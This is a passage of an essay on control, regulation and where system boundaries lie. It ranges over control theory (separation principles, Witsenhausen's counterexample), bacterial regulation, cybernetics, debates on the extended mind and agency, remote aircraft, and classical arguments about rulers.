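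A controller can turn a weak connection into an important one. Suppose the caretaker can heat and cool only room B, and changes its temperature by 1 degree per minute for every degree that room A is off target. If room A starts one degree too warm and room B starts at its target, room B is 8.5 degrees too cold after 16 minutes. Both temperatures then rise and fall about once an hour, and take several hours to settle. The wall is as thick as before, but the caretaker can no longer consider one room without the other. Whether a system has separate levels can therefore depend on how someone controls it.

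### Estimating and deciding

Engineers also divide control by task. One part of a controller, the *estimator*, infers the plant's state, and another part, the *control law*, determines the response. An engineer designing the control law would like to assume that the estimate is exact and have someone else handle its errors.

The chemist's tank shows when this is safe. Its temperature error *x* follows d*x*/d*t* = *x* + *u*, and the controller applies *u* = −3*z*, where *z* is its estimate of *x*. While the thermometer works, the estimator can compare its estimate with the reading and correct it by *g* times the difference:

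d*z*/d*t* = *z* + *u* + *g*(*x* − *z*).

Let *e* = *z* − *x* be the mistake. Then

d*e*/d*t* = (1 − *g*)*e* and d*x*/d*t* = −2*x* − 3*e*.

The equation for the mistake contains neither the temperature nor the control law's factor of 3. If *g* is 5, the mistake shrinks at a rate of 4 whatever the control law is. The mistake affects the temperature only until it dies away. If the tank starts one degree too hot and the estimator starts with an estimate of zero error, the temperature error rises briefly to 1.04 degrees, then falls to 0.31 after one unit of time. It would have fallen to 0.14 if the estimate had been exact from the start.

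The same thing happens in any linear plant, however many quantities make up its state. Trumpf and Trentelman (2015), in *A converse to the deterministic separation principle*, write the plant as

d*x*/d*t* = *Ax* + *Bu*, with measurements *y* = *Cx*.

Here *x* is a list of quantities, and *A*, *B* and *C* are tables of fixed numbers. The estimator has a table of corrections *G*, and the control law is *u* = *Fz*. Together they give

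d*x*/d*t* = (*A* + *BF*)*x* + *BFe* and d*e*/d*t* = (*A* − *GC*)*e*.

One engineer can choose *F* as if the whole state were visible, so that control errors shrink under *A* + *BF*. Another can choose *G* without knowing *F*, so that estimation errors shrink under *A* − *GC*. The complete system is then stable, a result engineers call the *separation principle*.

It relies on the estimator having the right model. If the tank's reaction is 5% stronger than the estimator assumes, the equation for the mistake becomes

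d*e*/d*t* = (1 − *g*)*e* − 0.05*x*.

The temperature now affects the error, so an engineer has to check the two parts together. The design usually still works when the discrepancies are small, but the principle no longer guarantees it.

Trumpf and Trentelman proved a converse result that, under mild conditions, any controller that stabilises such a plant can be treated as an estimator followed by a control law, though the division may exist only in the mathematics.

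A different separation principle applies to linear plants with random noise when the aim is to minimize the average cost. If the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve) and the cost grows with the square of the errors, the best controller combines the best estimator with the control law that would be best without noise. Both parts are linear. Many engineers assumed that linear rules would also be best when several controllers shared the work.

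### Two workers and a wagon

Witsenhausen's *A Counterexample in Stochastic Optimum Control* (1968) showed that they were wrong. The problem is purely mathematical, but we can picture it as a day worker and a night worker moving a wagon along a straight track. The wagon starts at a random distance from a mark, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. The day worker measures its position exactly and may move it, for a penalty of 0.04 times the square of the distance moved. The night worker can move it without penalty, but his reading of its position has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 metre. He doesn't know where it started or how far the day worker moved it. There is also a penalty equal to the square of the wagon's final distance from the mark. The two workers want the lowest average total penalty, and they can agree on their rules beforehand.

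Under a linear rule, the day worker moves the wagon a fixed fraction of the way to the mark, and the night worker moves it by a fixed fraction of his reading. The table compares some rules for the day worker, and in each case the night worker's response is the best possible or very close to it.

| Day worker's rule | Cost of the day's move | Cost of the final error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the wagon alone | 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
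| Move it all the way to the mark | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Move it 4.2% of the way, a best linear rule | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.960 |
| Move it to exactly 4 metres from the mark, on whichever side it started | 0.363 | 0.002 | 0.365 |

Linear rules barely improve on doing nothing. The two-point rule in the last row, taken from *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026), costs less than 40% as much. It often makes the day worker push the wagon away from the mark, but the night worker then only has to tell left from right, and his reading misleads him about once in 30,000 nights. The day worker's push moves the wagon and also signals its position. Witsenhausen's own version of the rule placed the wagon 5 metres from the mark and had a cost of 0.404.

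According to the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho, the problem is difficult because what the night worker learns from his reading depends on the day worker's rule. When the reading is 2 metres, the night worker should move the wagon 4 metres if the day worker followed the two-point rule, but 1.92 metres if the day worker left it alone. In the tank, by contrast, the estimator received every command the controller gave, so the commands cancelled out of the estimation error.

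Ho notes that if either worker uses a linear rule, the other's best reply is also linear. Two engineers who took turns improving one rule each could therefore reach a cost of 0.960 and stop there, because neither could lower it further alone. They would have to change both rules at once to reach the better solution, which has a cost of 0.365.

The problem would disappear if the night worker knew the wagon's starting position. The day worker could then leave the wagon alone, and the night worker could move it exactly to the mark without penalty. Witsenhausen expected such problems in large systems with distant or moving stations, such as air traffic control and space missions, where communication links suffer from delay and noise and cost money to run. He concluded that engineers should treat the links as part of the controlled system, and decisions about what to communicate as part of the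 control policy. In *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?*, Grover and Sahai (2010) argue that the main difficulty remains even if the controllers have a separate channel. They also studied versions with bounded noise and found that rules that sort positions into steps can outperform linear rules by an arbitrarily large factor.

A linear rule can still be best when one controller sends a message to another through its actions. In *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, Bansal and Başar (1987) proved that this is so whenever the cost contains no product of the two controllers' decisions. The cost in Witsenhausen's problem contains such a product because it squares the final error, which depends on both moves. If the night worker only had to report where the wagon started, the best rule would be linear. The day worker would push the wagon about a third further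 from the mark to make its position easier to read.

*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) establishes exactly when linear rules are best for Witsenhausen's original cost. If the standard deviation of the starting position is at most half that of the foggy reading, they are best whatever it costs to move the wagon. With the 5 metres used here, they are best only if moving the wagon costs at least 98 times as much as in the example. When linear rules are not best, no finite formula built from arithmetic, roots, exponentials and logarithms gives the day worker's best rule, even if he may use different formulas for different stretches of track. This result concerns only exact optimality, so simple rules may still come very close to the best cost.

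Adding a third shift makes the division of work sensitive to small changes. Zhu and Başar searched numerically for the best linear rules when a middle worker has an imprecise reading and faces the same penalty as the day worker. In the rules they found, the day worker does almost everything if the standard deviation of the wagon's starting position is below 4.7 metres. Between 4.7 and 5.3 metres, the first two workers share the job, and above 5.3 metres they leave nearly all of it to the last. The best division changes abruptly at each threshold, so someone designing one worker's rule needs to know the whole situation.

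### A controller made by what it controls

In all these examples, somebody outside the system designed the levels. But a bacterium has to build its own controllers, with the same materials and energy it uses to build the rest of the cell. In *Biological regulation*, Bich, Mossio and colleagues consider what could make one part of such a cell the regulator of another.

Bich and colleagues begin with the network of reactions that produces and maintains the cell, which they call its *constitutive regime*. Much of the control in this network comes from enzymes, proteins that speed up particular reactions without being used up. The network can absorb many disturbances without a regulator. In the chemoton, a theoretical cell devised by the Hungarian chemical engineer Tibor Gánti, three cycles of reactions supply materials, copy a template molecule and enlarge the membrane. Each cycle depends on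 the others' products, so when the nutrient supply changes, the cycles adjust one another's rates until the cell settles again. Bich and colleagues call this *dynamic stability* and see no reason to attribute it to any single part.

A network can include feedback and still have no regulator in the sense used by Bich and colleagues. Suppose a chain of reactions makes a substance N, which inhibits the first enzyme in the chain. The chain makes N at a rate of *v*/(1 + *N*), where *v* is the supply of raw material and *N* is the amount of the product, and the cell uses it up at a rate of *N*. When *v* is 2, the amount settles at 1. When the supply doubles to 4, the amount rises to only 1.56, whereas without the inhibition it would double. Bich and colleagues call this a borderline case but classify it as dynamic stability. The enzyme that N inhibits is itself part of the chain, and the amounts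 of the substances determine everything that happens.

A large network that relies on this kind of stability adjusts slowly to a disturbance, because the effects have to spread through many local interactions. Similarly, if all the partitions are the same, temperature differences take about twenty times as long to fade in a row of ten cubicles as in a row of two. A dedicated regulator can respond faster by acting directly on the parts that need to change.

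For Bich and colleagues, a regulator must meet five conditions:

- The cell produces it.
- It is *dynamically decoupled* from the constitutive regime, which means that it works on a different timescale and that its activity doesn't depend on how much of it the cell has made.
- A specific change inside or outside the cell sets it off.
- It switches the cell from one available way of working to another.
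- The new way of working copes with the change.

### How a bacterium steers

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims using five to ten rotating filaments called flagella. When they all turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then sets off in a new direction. The cell tumbles less often when conditions are improving, so it gradually moves towards food and away from poisons. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*.

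*Control Mechanisms* (Bich and Bechtel, 2022) describes the steps. Five types of receptor in the cell's membrane bind to different chemicals. Binding changes a receptor's shape, which affects how much phosphate the protein CheA passes to another protein, CheY. When CheY has phosphate attached, it binds to a part of the flagellar motor called FliM and makes the motor turn clockwise. Without phosphate, CheY doesn't bind to the motor, and the motor turns anticlockwise.

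These steps would let the cell respond to the amount of food around it, but it needs two more proteins to detect whether the amount is rising. CheR steadily attaches small chemical groups to the receptors, which makes them more responsive. CheB removes these groups, and works faster when CheA is active. Both proteins act more slowly than the receptors respond, so the receptors' sensitivity reflects conditions a little while ago, and the signal to the motor reflects what has changed since. As a result, the same percentage change in a chemical produces the same response over a 100,000-fold range of concentrations.

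Metabolism makes all these proteins and supplies their energy. But the cell can start a tumble by adding phosphate to the CheY it already has, without making more. Bich and colleagues therefore treat the receptors and signalling proteins as a regulator, decoupled from the metabolism and the flagella. They add that biologists have established this decoupling for most, but not all, of the cases studied.

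The decoupling also has limits. The signalling proteins are independent of metabolism only while it supplies them with phosphate, and a starving cell eventually runs out. The receptors are not separate from the flagella in Ashby's sense, because where the cell swims determines which chemicals its receptors detect next. This makes them part of the same feedback loop, which runs through the surrounding water.

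### How a bacterium changes its diet

The *lac* operon is a group of genes for three enzymes that *E. coli* needs to digest the sugar lactose. The cell uses glucose first because it gets energy from it more efficiently, so making these enzymes is usually a waste when glucose is available.

Two proteins control the genes. The *lac* repressor sits on the DNA and prevents the cell from reading the genes, but when lactose is present, the repressor changes shape and lets go. The other protein, CAP, helps the cell start reading. CAP works only when bound to a small molecule called cAMP, which is plentiful when glucose is absent. The cell reads the genes only if the repressor is off the DNA and CAP is active.

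| Glucose | Lactose | Repressor | CAP | Genes for digesting lactose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | Off the DNA | Inactive | Off |
| Present | Absent | On the DNA | Inactive | Off |
| Absent | Present | Off the DNA | Active | On |
| Absent | Absent | On the DNA | Active | Off |

A cell contains only about four copies of the repressor, and this number hardly varies. When lactose arrives, these molecules change shape, and the cell starts making different enzymes. Bich and colleagues conclude that the *lac* operon meets all five of their conditions.

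### Whether the line is too sharp

Some philosophers of biology who otherwise sympathize with this account doubt its sharp distinction between control and regulation. Comparing the *lac* operon with the inhibited enzyme supports their doubt. Lactose disables the repressor in the same way N disables the enzyme, by attaching to one part of the protein and changing how another part works. Bich and colleagues say that a regulator's input cannot simply be the concentration of a substance in the cell's metabolism. Yet the *lac* operon responds to two sugars that the cell digests, and it detects the lack of one of them through the concentration of cAMP.

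The repressor and the inhibited enzyme still differ, because the repressor only controls the genes, whereas the enzyme also carries out a step in the chain it helps to control. A protein might do both jobs to varying degrees, but the distinction would still be useful. Similarly, the walls between Simon's rooms could have any thickness, and a caretaker can ignore the cubicles when the walls are thick enough.

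Bich and Bechtel later reserved the term "control mechanism" for something that measures a condition and uses the result to change how another mechanism works. This excludes an enzyme that only speeds up a reaction, although it exerted control in the earlier account. They also stress that control mechanisms often share signals, which helps the cell coordinate its responses. But the cell has to keep some signals separate so that it can respond to one condition without also responding to others. On this view, the controllers in a cell are only partly separate from one another.

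Bich (2024) goes further in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, putting regulatory control at the centre of the theory. Earlier versions explained an organism's purposes by its ability to produce and replace its own parts, which Bich now thinks leaves out too much of what organisms do. If Bich is right, it is misleading to picture evolution adding a regulator to an already complete cell, because self-regulation is part of what makes the cell a living system.

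### Distinct but inside

The signalling proteins in *E. coli* are a distinct controller, although they float in the same fluid as much of what they control. Over a few seconds, their behaviour depends on the receptors and hardly at all on how fast the cell makes proteins. Over longer periods, they depend completely on metabolism, which makes and powers them. A thermostat is different, since the house doesn't build it and the thermostat survives if the furnace breaks down.

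The three senses of "separate" leave out this dependence. A controller can be separate in behaviour from the thing it controls and still exist only because of it. The thing controlled can also depend on its controller. A cell that never switched to lactose when its glucose ran out might starve, and its repressors would be lost with it.

A regulator inside the cell can also change separately from what it regulates. A bacterium whose receptors came to bind a new chemical could swim towards it with the same CheY, flagella and metabolism. Bich and colleagues think this independence helped living things become more complex, because a change to a regulator is less likely to be fatal than a change to the reactions that keep the cell alive.

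## Who decides where the boundary lies

The receptors that steer *E. coli* are part of a feedback loop that runs through the water around the cell. A biologist can count that water as part of the system or as its surroundings, and the bacterium swims the same way either way. So whether a controller and what it controls are "the same system" depends at least partly on who is describing them.

### A system as a list of variables

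Ashby defined a system as "a list of variables", which an experimenter chooses with some interest in mind. He thought that pointing at an object would not define a system, because every object has infinitely many properties that someone could study. A pendulum has a length and a position, but also a temperature, an electrical conductivity, a little radioactivity and some bacteria on its surface.

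Experimenters can propose any list, but most lists fail the test that the same values must always lead to the same next values. The pendulum's angle fails until the experimenter adds its velocity, and adding the mass of the bob instead doesn't help. Biologists had similar trouble when rats responded differently to what seemed to be the same diet, until Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins.

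A quantity outside the list can still determine how the listed quantities change. Ashby calls such a quantity a *parameter*. In his formula *n*′ = *n* + *a*, *n* grows by *a* at each step. The formula gives the next value of *n* but not of *a*, which somebody or something outside has to supply. Moving the boundary outwards can turn a parameter into a variable that the system produces for itself.

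### Three boundaries around one thermostat

Suppose three people are working on the heating of a room, and each draws a different boundary. An electrician tests the thermostat's switch on a bench by warming it with a hair dryer. A heating engineer wants to know whether the heater is powerful enough for the room. An energy adviser wants to estimate next winter's bill.

| Inside the boundary | What acts on it from outside | What it acts on outside |
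|---|---|---|
| Switch | Air temperature, dial setting | The heater |
| Switch and heater | Air temperature, dial setting | The room |
| Switch, heater and room | Weather, dial setting | The street, which it warms slightly |

An electrician testing a thermostat with a hair dryer sets the air temperature herself, so she can treat it as a parameter. Once the thermostat is back on the wall, the air temperature depends on what the switch did a few minutes earlier. Anyone who wants to predict what the switch will do without measuring the air must then include the temperature and the heater in the system.

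The adviser's boundary leaves nothing outside for the heating to control. Heat leaks into the street, but the heating doesn't keep the street at any particular temperature. The enclosed system stays near 20 degrees. In *Second Order Cybernetics*, Glanville imagines finding an object that stays equally warm however cold its surroundings are. The finder could guess that it contains a heater and a switch, but would not have observed either. Over an hour or so, a well-insulated tank of warm water would look much the same.

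Within the adviser's wide boundary, the switch still responds to the temperature, and the dial still determines where the temperature settles. Treating the room and the thermostat as one system determines which variables are on the list, but not what each of them does. Even a complete list may not show which part is the controller, as Willems argued about the door and its closer.

### Observed systems and observing systems

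Ashby's experimenter chooses the list but is not on it, an exclusion that some cyberneticians began to question in the late 1960s. According to Glanville, the turning point was a 1968 paper, "The Cybernetics of Cybernetics", in which the anthropologist Margaret Mead asked why the newly formed American Society for Cybernetics should not study itself as a system. Scott (2004), in *Second-order cybernetics*, dates the standard terms to 1974, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster distinguished *first-order cybernetics*, the study of observed systems, from *second-order cybernetics*, the study of observing systems.

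Von Foerster (1979), in *Cybernetics of Cybernetics*, started from a remark by the biologist Humberto Maturana: "Anything said is said by an observer." He rejected the ideal of a description that leaves out the observer's properties, because an observer without properties could not describe anything. He also cited the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who held that a first-order observer states the system's purpose, while a second-order observer states his own. As a first-order observer, an energy adviser would say that the heating is there to keep people comfortable. As a second-order observer, she would add that she included the whole house in the system because her client wants a smaller bill.

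To illustrate what an observer contributes to a description, von Foerster argued that if Mr X calls a painting obscene, we learn a lot about Mr X and very little about the painting. Glanville similarly described "controller" and "controlled" as roles that an observer assigns.

The comparison with obscenity is only partly convincing. Two people who both list the room's temperature and the position of the switch will make the same prediction and can check it with a thermometer, but they may have no way to settle a disagreement about the painting. The observer's interests explain why they chose that list, but not why it leads to correct predictions.

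Glanville accepts that first-order cybernetics is enough for many control problems, but he regards it as a special case in which the observed thing affects the observer too little to matter. This describes the electrician and her switch well, but it fits an anthropologist badly, because her hosts behave differently when she is present and she changes her questions in response. She may have to add herself to the list before it passes Ashby's test.

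### The stick and the notebook

Bateson (1970), in *Form, Substance, and Difference*, asked whether the mental system of a blind man walking down a street with a stick ends at his skin, at the handle, halfway down the stick or at its tip. He thought none of these answers made sense. Information about the street travels along the stick to the man's hand and affects his next step, so a boundary anywhere on the stick would leave out part of the process that explains his walking. We need to include the man, the stick and the street to explain how he walks, but we can leave out the stick if we want to explain how he eats his lunch.

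Bateson's rule was to draw the boundary so that it doesn't cut any pathway in a way that leaves the behaviour unexplained. The boundary therefore depends on the question, but for a definite question, many boundaries are wrong.

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that if we would call a process part of thinking when it happens inside the head, we should also do so when it happens outside. In their example, Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful facts in a notebook, looks up the address and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. They didn't extend this to every useful object.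 Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says.

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, also philosophers, replied that being coupled to a thing is not the same as being part of it. One of their examples was a thermostat with a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes. The strip and the heating affect each other, but the bending happens only in the strip. Similarly, the burning of fuel in a steam engine and the arms of its governor affect each other, but nothing burns in the arms. So the close connection between Otto's brain and his notebook does not show that any thinking happens in the notebook. Adams and Aizawa also held that thinking requires states that have meaning in themselves, whereas marks on paper mean something only because people have agreed on how to read them.

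Clark answered that the right sort of coupling makes the notebook part of a larger system, and that this larger system does the remembering. He had never claimed that coupling makes the notebook itself think, just as a single neuron doesn't think even though it is part of a brain that does. Adams and Aizawa could accept that there is a larger system and still deny that remembering takes place throughout it. They pointed out that most parts of an air-conditioning system do not cool any air.

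Both sides have a point that applies to control. The whole loop keeps the room warm, but only the thermostat compares the temperature with 20 degrees. It is harder to say whether Otto's notebook is part of his mind, because people agree much less about what counts as remembering than about what counts as heating a room.

### Whether a thermostat is an agent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues, reinforcement learning researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that the boundary is only one of several things an observer has to choose. They adopt a definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adjusts its actions to pursue that goal. They claim that we can't tell whether a thermostat meets any of these conditions without first making some choice. They call the whole set of choices a *reference frame*.

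*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes a case where the theorist chooses the boundary. A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before using it. A theorist can treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game, and this choice changes what counts as playing perfectly.

Moving the boundary can change whether a digital thermostat is a poor one or the best possible, without changing how comfortable the room is. Suppose the thermostat rounds the temperature to the nearest degree and never heats when the reading is 20. At that reading, the air is equally likely to be at 19.6 or 20.4 degrees, and the room should be heated only at 19.6, so the thermostat is right half the time. If the rounding is part of the thermostat, it receives the exact temperature, and it is a poor thermostat because a perfect rule would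 be right every time. If the rounding is part of the surroundings, the thermostat receives only the number 20, and it is the best possible because no rule can be right more than half the time.

Jiang lists the best possible rule and its score among the quantities that change with the boundary. In the smallest example, a program receives a reward of 1 in one situation and 0 in another, and the two are equally common. The standard theory guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with one boundary but only −0.5 with another, even though the program and its data are identical. The second guarantee is useless because rewards in this example cannot be negative. Jiang also identifies things that stay the same, including the average reward that a given rule earns and the behaviour of many learning programs. Abel and colleagues mention only the quantities that change.

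*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the appliance on when the room is cold, making the room colder. It doesn't adapt, so by this definition it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat and the process that created it are an agent when taken together.

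Kenton and colleagues' method also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. They describe a learning program with one part that chooses actions and another that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed diagram of this program contains two agents, and a coarser diagram contains one. They regard both diagrams as accurate.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method also makes the analyst separate ordinary variables, such as which way a mouse runs, from "mechanism" variables, such as the mouse's rule for choosing. Kenton and colleagues don't explain what makes something a mechanism. In the paper's example, the method finds an agent when the analyst labels some variables as mechanisms, but finds none in the same causal model without labels. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* offers a definition that doesn't need these labels, so this particular dependence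 on the analyst may be a fault in the method rather than a feature of agency.

The other two conditions are goals and adaptation. Abel and colleagues note that we can attribute some goal to anything that produces an output. We could say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill, or that the goal of a broken thermostat whose output never changes is to produce that output. We therefore need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A working thermostat changes its output as the room cools but follows the same rule throughout, so it adapts only if adaptation means changing the output rather than the rule. Virgo and colleagues found that we have similar freedom in deciding what a regulator "believes".

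### Whether the choice is arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call these choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where it doesn't imply arbitrariness. A passenger who walks forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train travelling at 100 is moving at 5 relative to the train and 105 relative to the track. Once we choose a frame, the speed is fixed, and anyone can convert it to the other frame. Observers in both frames also agree about whether the passenger reached the buffet car before it closed.

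Some facts about control don't depend on how an observer describes the system. Where we draw the boundary between a thermostat and the room doesn't affect how comfortable the room is. Powers's test also distinguishes a working thermostat from one jammed in the "on" position, because only the working one compensates for an open window.

Abel and colleagues could reply that using Powers's test is itself a choice of frame. It is, but the choice is useful because it lets us predict what will happen the next time someone opens a window. Saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to what we already know from the slope. Abel and colleagues mention a similar principle, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal that we should treat something as an agent when doing so is useful. They leave open which principle is best, and they do not yet have a precise definition of a reference frame.

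### Three grounds for choosing

One reason to prefer a boundary is that it allows better predictions, and Ashby's test and Bateson's rule both depend on this. But prediction alone doesn't tell us where to stop adding variables, because another relevant variable never makes the best available prediction worse. Someone who cared only about predicting the room's temperature would go on to include the weather, the gas supply and the householder's holiday plans.

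It also makes sense to draw a boundary between two parts when people can change one without changing the other. A householder can replace a thermostat without replacing the heater, for example. But in an old thermostat, a single strip of metal may serve as both thermometer and switch, so nobody can replace one without the other.

We can also look for a narrow interface, a place where few quantities pass from one side to the other. The wall between Simon's two rooms was one, because over several hours each room affected the other only through its average temperature. The philosopher John Haugeland applied Simon's idea to the mind. He argued that people interact with their surroundings too richly for the skin to be a narrow interface, so it is a poor place to draw the mind's boundary.

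### A remotely flown aircraft

These grounds can conflict. The MQ-9 Reaper is an American military aircraft with nobody on board. A pilot and a sensor operator can fly it by satellite from a ground station on another continent, while an autopilot on the aircraft keeps it steady. If it is flying at 80 metres per second and the pilot's response reaches it two seconds after the camera takes a picture, it has travelled 160 metres since the picture was taken.

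We could draw a boundary at the satellite link, with the crew on one side and the aircraft on the other. Or we could draw one at the wires from the autopilot to the motors that move the control surfaces on the wings and tail, which would put the autopilot on the same side as the crew.

| Ground | Boundary at the satellite link | Boundary at the autopilot's wires |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next half second | Good | Poor |
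| Predicting the next ten minutes | Poor | Poor |
| Altering the parts independently | Fairly good | Poor |
| Narrow interface | Good | Good |

To predict what the aircraft will do in the next half second, we need to include the aircraft, the autopilot, the air and any commands already on their way. We can ignore what the pilot is deciding now, because his commands will arrive too late. Over ten minutes, the pilot's decisions determine where the aircraft goes, so we have to include him, and perhaps the commander who tells him what to look for. If the link fails, the aircraft follows a route stored on board, and we can leave the pilot out again.

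Crews can hand over to one another during a long flight, which suggests that the link between pilot and aircraft is a good place for a boundary. But the two sides are not fully independent, because the pilot must correct more gently if the signal takes a slower route, even though the aircraft is unchanged. The autopilot is much harder to separate from the wings. Its settings suit one particular airframe, and engineers would have to work them out again if they changed the wings.

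The amount of information crossing a boundary is a poor guide to how much the parts depend on it, because a few numbers that arrive many times a second can keep an aircraft in the air. The autopilot's wires carry only a few numbers for how far each surface should move, while the satellite link has to carry video. Judged by the interface alone, the wires seem an excellent boundary, but they connect two parts that engineers have to design together.

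The satellite link is the best boundary overall, which may be why it seems natural to call the pilot and the aircraft separate. But an accident investigator can't always use that boundary. Suppose the aircraft pitches up and down more and more violently until it crashes. An investigator who lists only the aircraft's motion and the position of the pilot's stick will find that the same push on the stick steadies the aircraft at one moment and worsens the pitching at another. By Ashby's test, her list is incomplete. Once she adds the commands and pictures still in transit, the contradiction disappears, and she can see that the pilot was correcting movements that had already reversed. A colleague investigating a crack in the wing can leave the link out.

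## Giving orders and carrying them out

The commander who tells a Reaper drone's pilot which road to watch never touches the controls. Unlike the autopilot that receives the pilot's commands, the pilot can misunderstand an order or object to it. When the pilot obeys, it isn't obvious whether the commander took part in the act or only caused it from outside.

### The ruler who does not act

In Plato's *Statesman*, which Harold Fowler translated in 1925, a visitor to Athens and a young man try to define the art of ruling. They count it as an intellectual skill, like arithmetic, because a king can do little with his hands to keep his position. But someone doing arithmetic is finished once he has the answer, while an architect must keep giving each workman orders until the building is complete. Plato groups kings with architects and distinguishes them from heralds, who only pass on someone else's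 orders.

Plato then separates the ruler from the people most easily mistaken for him. A general knows how to fight a war and an orator knows how to persuade a crowd, but the ruler decides whether to go to war and whether to use persuasion or force. Judges apply laws they receive from the king. Plato concludes that the kingly art "ought not to act itself" but should direct the arts that can act, and choose the right moment to begin.

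In *The Human Condition*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt traced a lasting mistake to this passage. Greek had two verbs for acting: *archein*, to begin (and also to rule), and *prattein*, to carry through. In the older Greek understanding, as Arendt describes it, these were two parts of one activity. One person started an enterprise, and others joined for their own reasons and helped to finish it. The beginner therefore needed the others and could not be sure how it would turn out. Plato wanted the beginner to remain its complete master. To do that, the beginner had to become a ruler who stayed out of the work, and the helpers had to become people who obeyed orders.

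Arendt thought Plato modeled the division between giving orders and carrying them out on the Greek household, where the master knew what to do and the slaves did it without needing to know. Craft made the division look natural, because a carpenter first pictures a bed and then builds it, and different people can do the two stages. She thought political action loses its meaning when some people do the thinking and others do the acting.

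She is right about Plato's conclusion, but the rest of the dialogue fits her account less well. Plato insists that generalship is a science, so his general is not a slave who acts without knowing. His ruler also does more than issue an order and leave. Plato compares laws to the instructions a doctor writes down before a long journey. If the doctor comes home early and finds that the weather has changed, it would be ridiculous for him to insist on the old prescription. A ruler needs laws only because he cannot sit beside every citizen for life. Plato prefers the example of a ship's captain, who keeps constant watch and relies on his skill instead of written rules. In engineering terms, Plato's ideal ruler uses feedback, and laws are an open-loop substitute for when he can't be present.

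None of this answers Arendt's main complaint, because only the captain can change the plan. Plato even argues that a doctor who forces a better treatment on an unwilling patient does him no wrong. Plato's ruler finds out how the citizens are doing, but they have no say in what he does about it.

### An army and its general

Aristotle, in the *Metaphysics*, asked whether the good of the universe is something separate from it or lies in the order of its parts. He answered that it is probably both, just as an army's good lies in both its order and its general. It lies more in the general, because the order depends on him and not the reverse. Aquinas, in his commentary on the *Metaphysics*, explained that soldiers keep their order to achieve the victory the general wants, and that he doesn't want victory for the sake of the order.

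Aristotle's claim is wrong as a description of how armies behave. A general whose left flank has collapsed gives different orders from one whose flank is holding, so by Ashby's test he depends on the army just as it depends on him. Aquinas's version is about purposes, where dependence can be one-way. A thermostat switches the heater on and off to keep a room at 20 degrees, but nobody chooses that temperature in order to make the heater switch. This doesn't show that the army's good lies in the general himself. If he died and his deputy took over, the soldiers would still keep their ranks in order to win.

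Aristotle also mentions a household, but it differs from Arendt's. Its free members are the least able to act as they please, because most of what they do is laid down for them. The slaves and animals contribute little to the common good and live mostly at random. So the people who share most in the household's purpose are the most tightly bound by its order, which is closer to Arendt's idea of a joint enterprise than to a master with his instruments. Aristotle nevertheless ends the chapter with Homer's line that there should be one ruler. Arendt points out that Greek writers usually applied that line to armies and households, not cities.

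### A king with nothing to do

An architect has to stay until the building is finished. In 1715 and 1716, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and the English philosopher Samuel Clarke, a defender of Isaac Newton, argued about whether a ruler who had planned well enough could stop giving orders altogether. *Correspondence* (Leibniz and Clarke, 2000) is about God's relation to the world, but much of the argument uses watchmakers and kings as examples.

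In a passage of his *Opticks* that the Newton Project reproduces with the letters, Newton suggested that the planets and comets disturb one another slightly, and that these irregularities would probably grow until God had to put the system in order again. Leibniz mocked the idea of a God who has to wind up his watch from time to time, and even clean and mend it. The more often a watchmaker has to mend his work, Leibniz wrote, the less skilful he must be.

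Clarke replied that the comparison fails because a watchmaker only arranges weights and springs, whose forces do not come from him, so the watch can run without him. God, Clarke argued, made the forces of nature and keeps them in existence, so nothing can run without God. Clarke then imagined a king whose country always ran without his attention or orders. Such a country would be "merely a nominal kingdom", and its ruler would not deserve the title of king. Clarke added that people who say a country can manage well in this way may reasonably be suspected of wanting to get rid of the king.

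In *Mr. Leibnitz's Second Paper*, Leibniz answered that he had said only that the world did not need repairs, not that it could exist without God, who continually preserves it. He held that perfect government requires foreseeing everything that could go wrong and arranging a remedy beforehand. He thought it absurd to say that a king was king in name only because he had his subjects so well educated, and looked after their livelihoods so carefully, that they stayed capable and loyal and he never had to correct them.

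Clarke said he agreed with Leibniz if preserving the world means that God acts on everything in it all the time. But if it means what a king does when he forms good subjects and then leaves them alone, Clarke argued, God would be a real creator "but only a nominal governor". Leibniz replied that they did agree about preservation but still differed over whether God's machine ever goes wrong.

Clarke assumes that nothing can act where it is not present. In his view, God can govern everything because he is everywhere, and he governs at every moment. Leibniz replied that presence alone explains little, since a man whose thoughts are wandering does not see what is in front of him. Leibniz's own argument assumes that God's foresight is so complete that no disturbance is left to correct. Clarke also believed in God's foresight, and held that the disorder of the planets and its later repair were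 both part of the original plan, so the repair is a correction only from a human point of view. If God is everywhere, foresees everything and keeps everything going, it is unclear how much of their disagreement about government remains.

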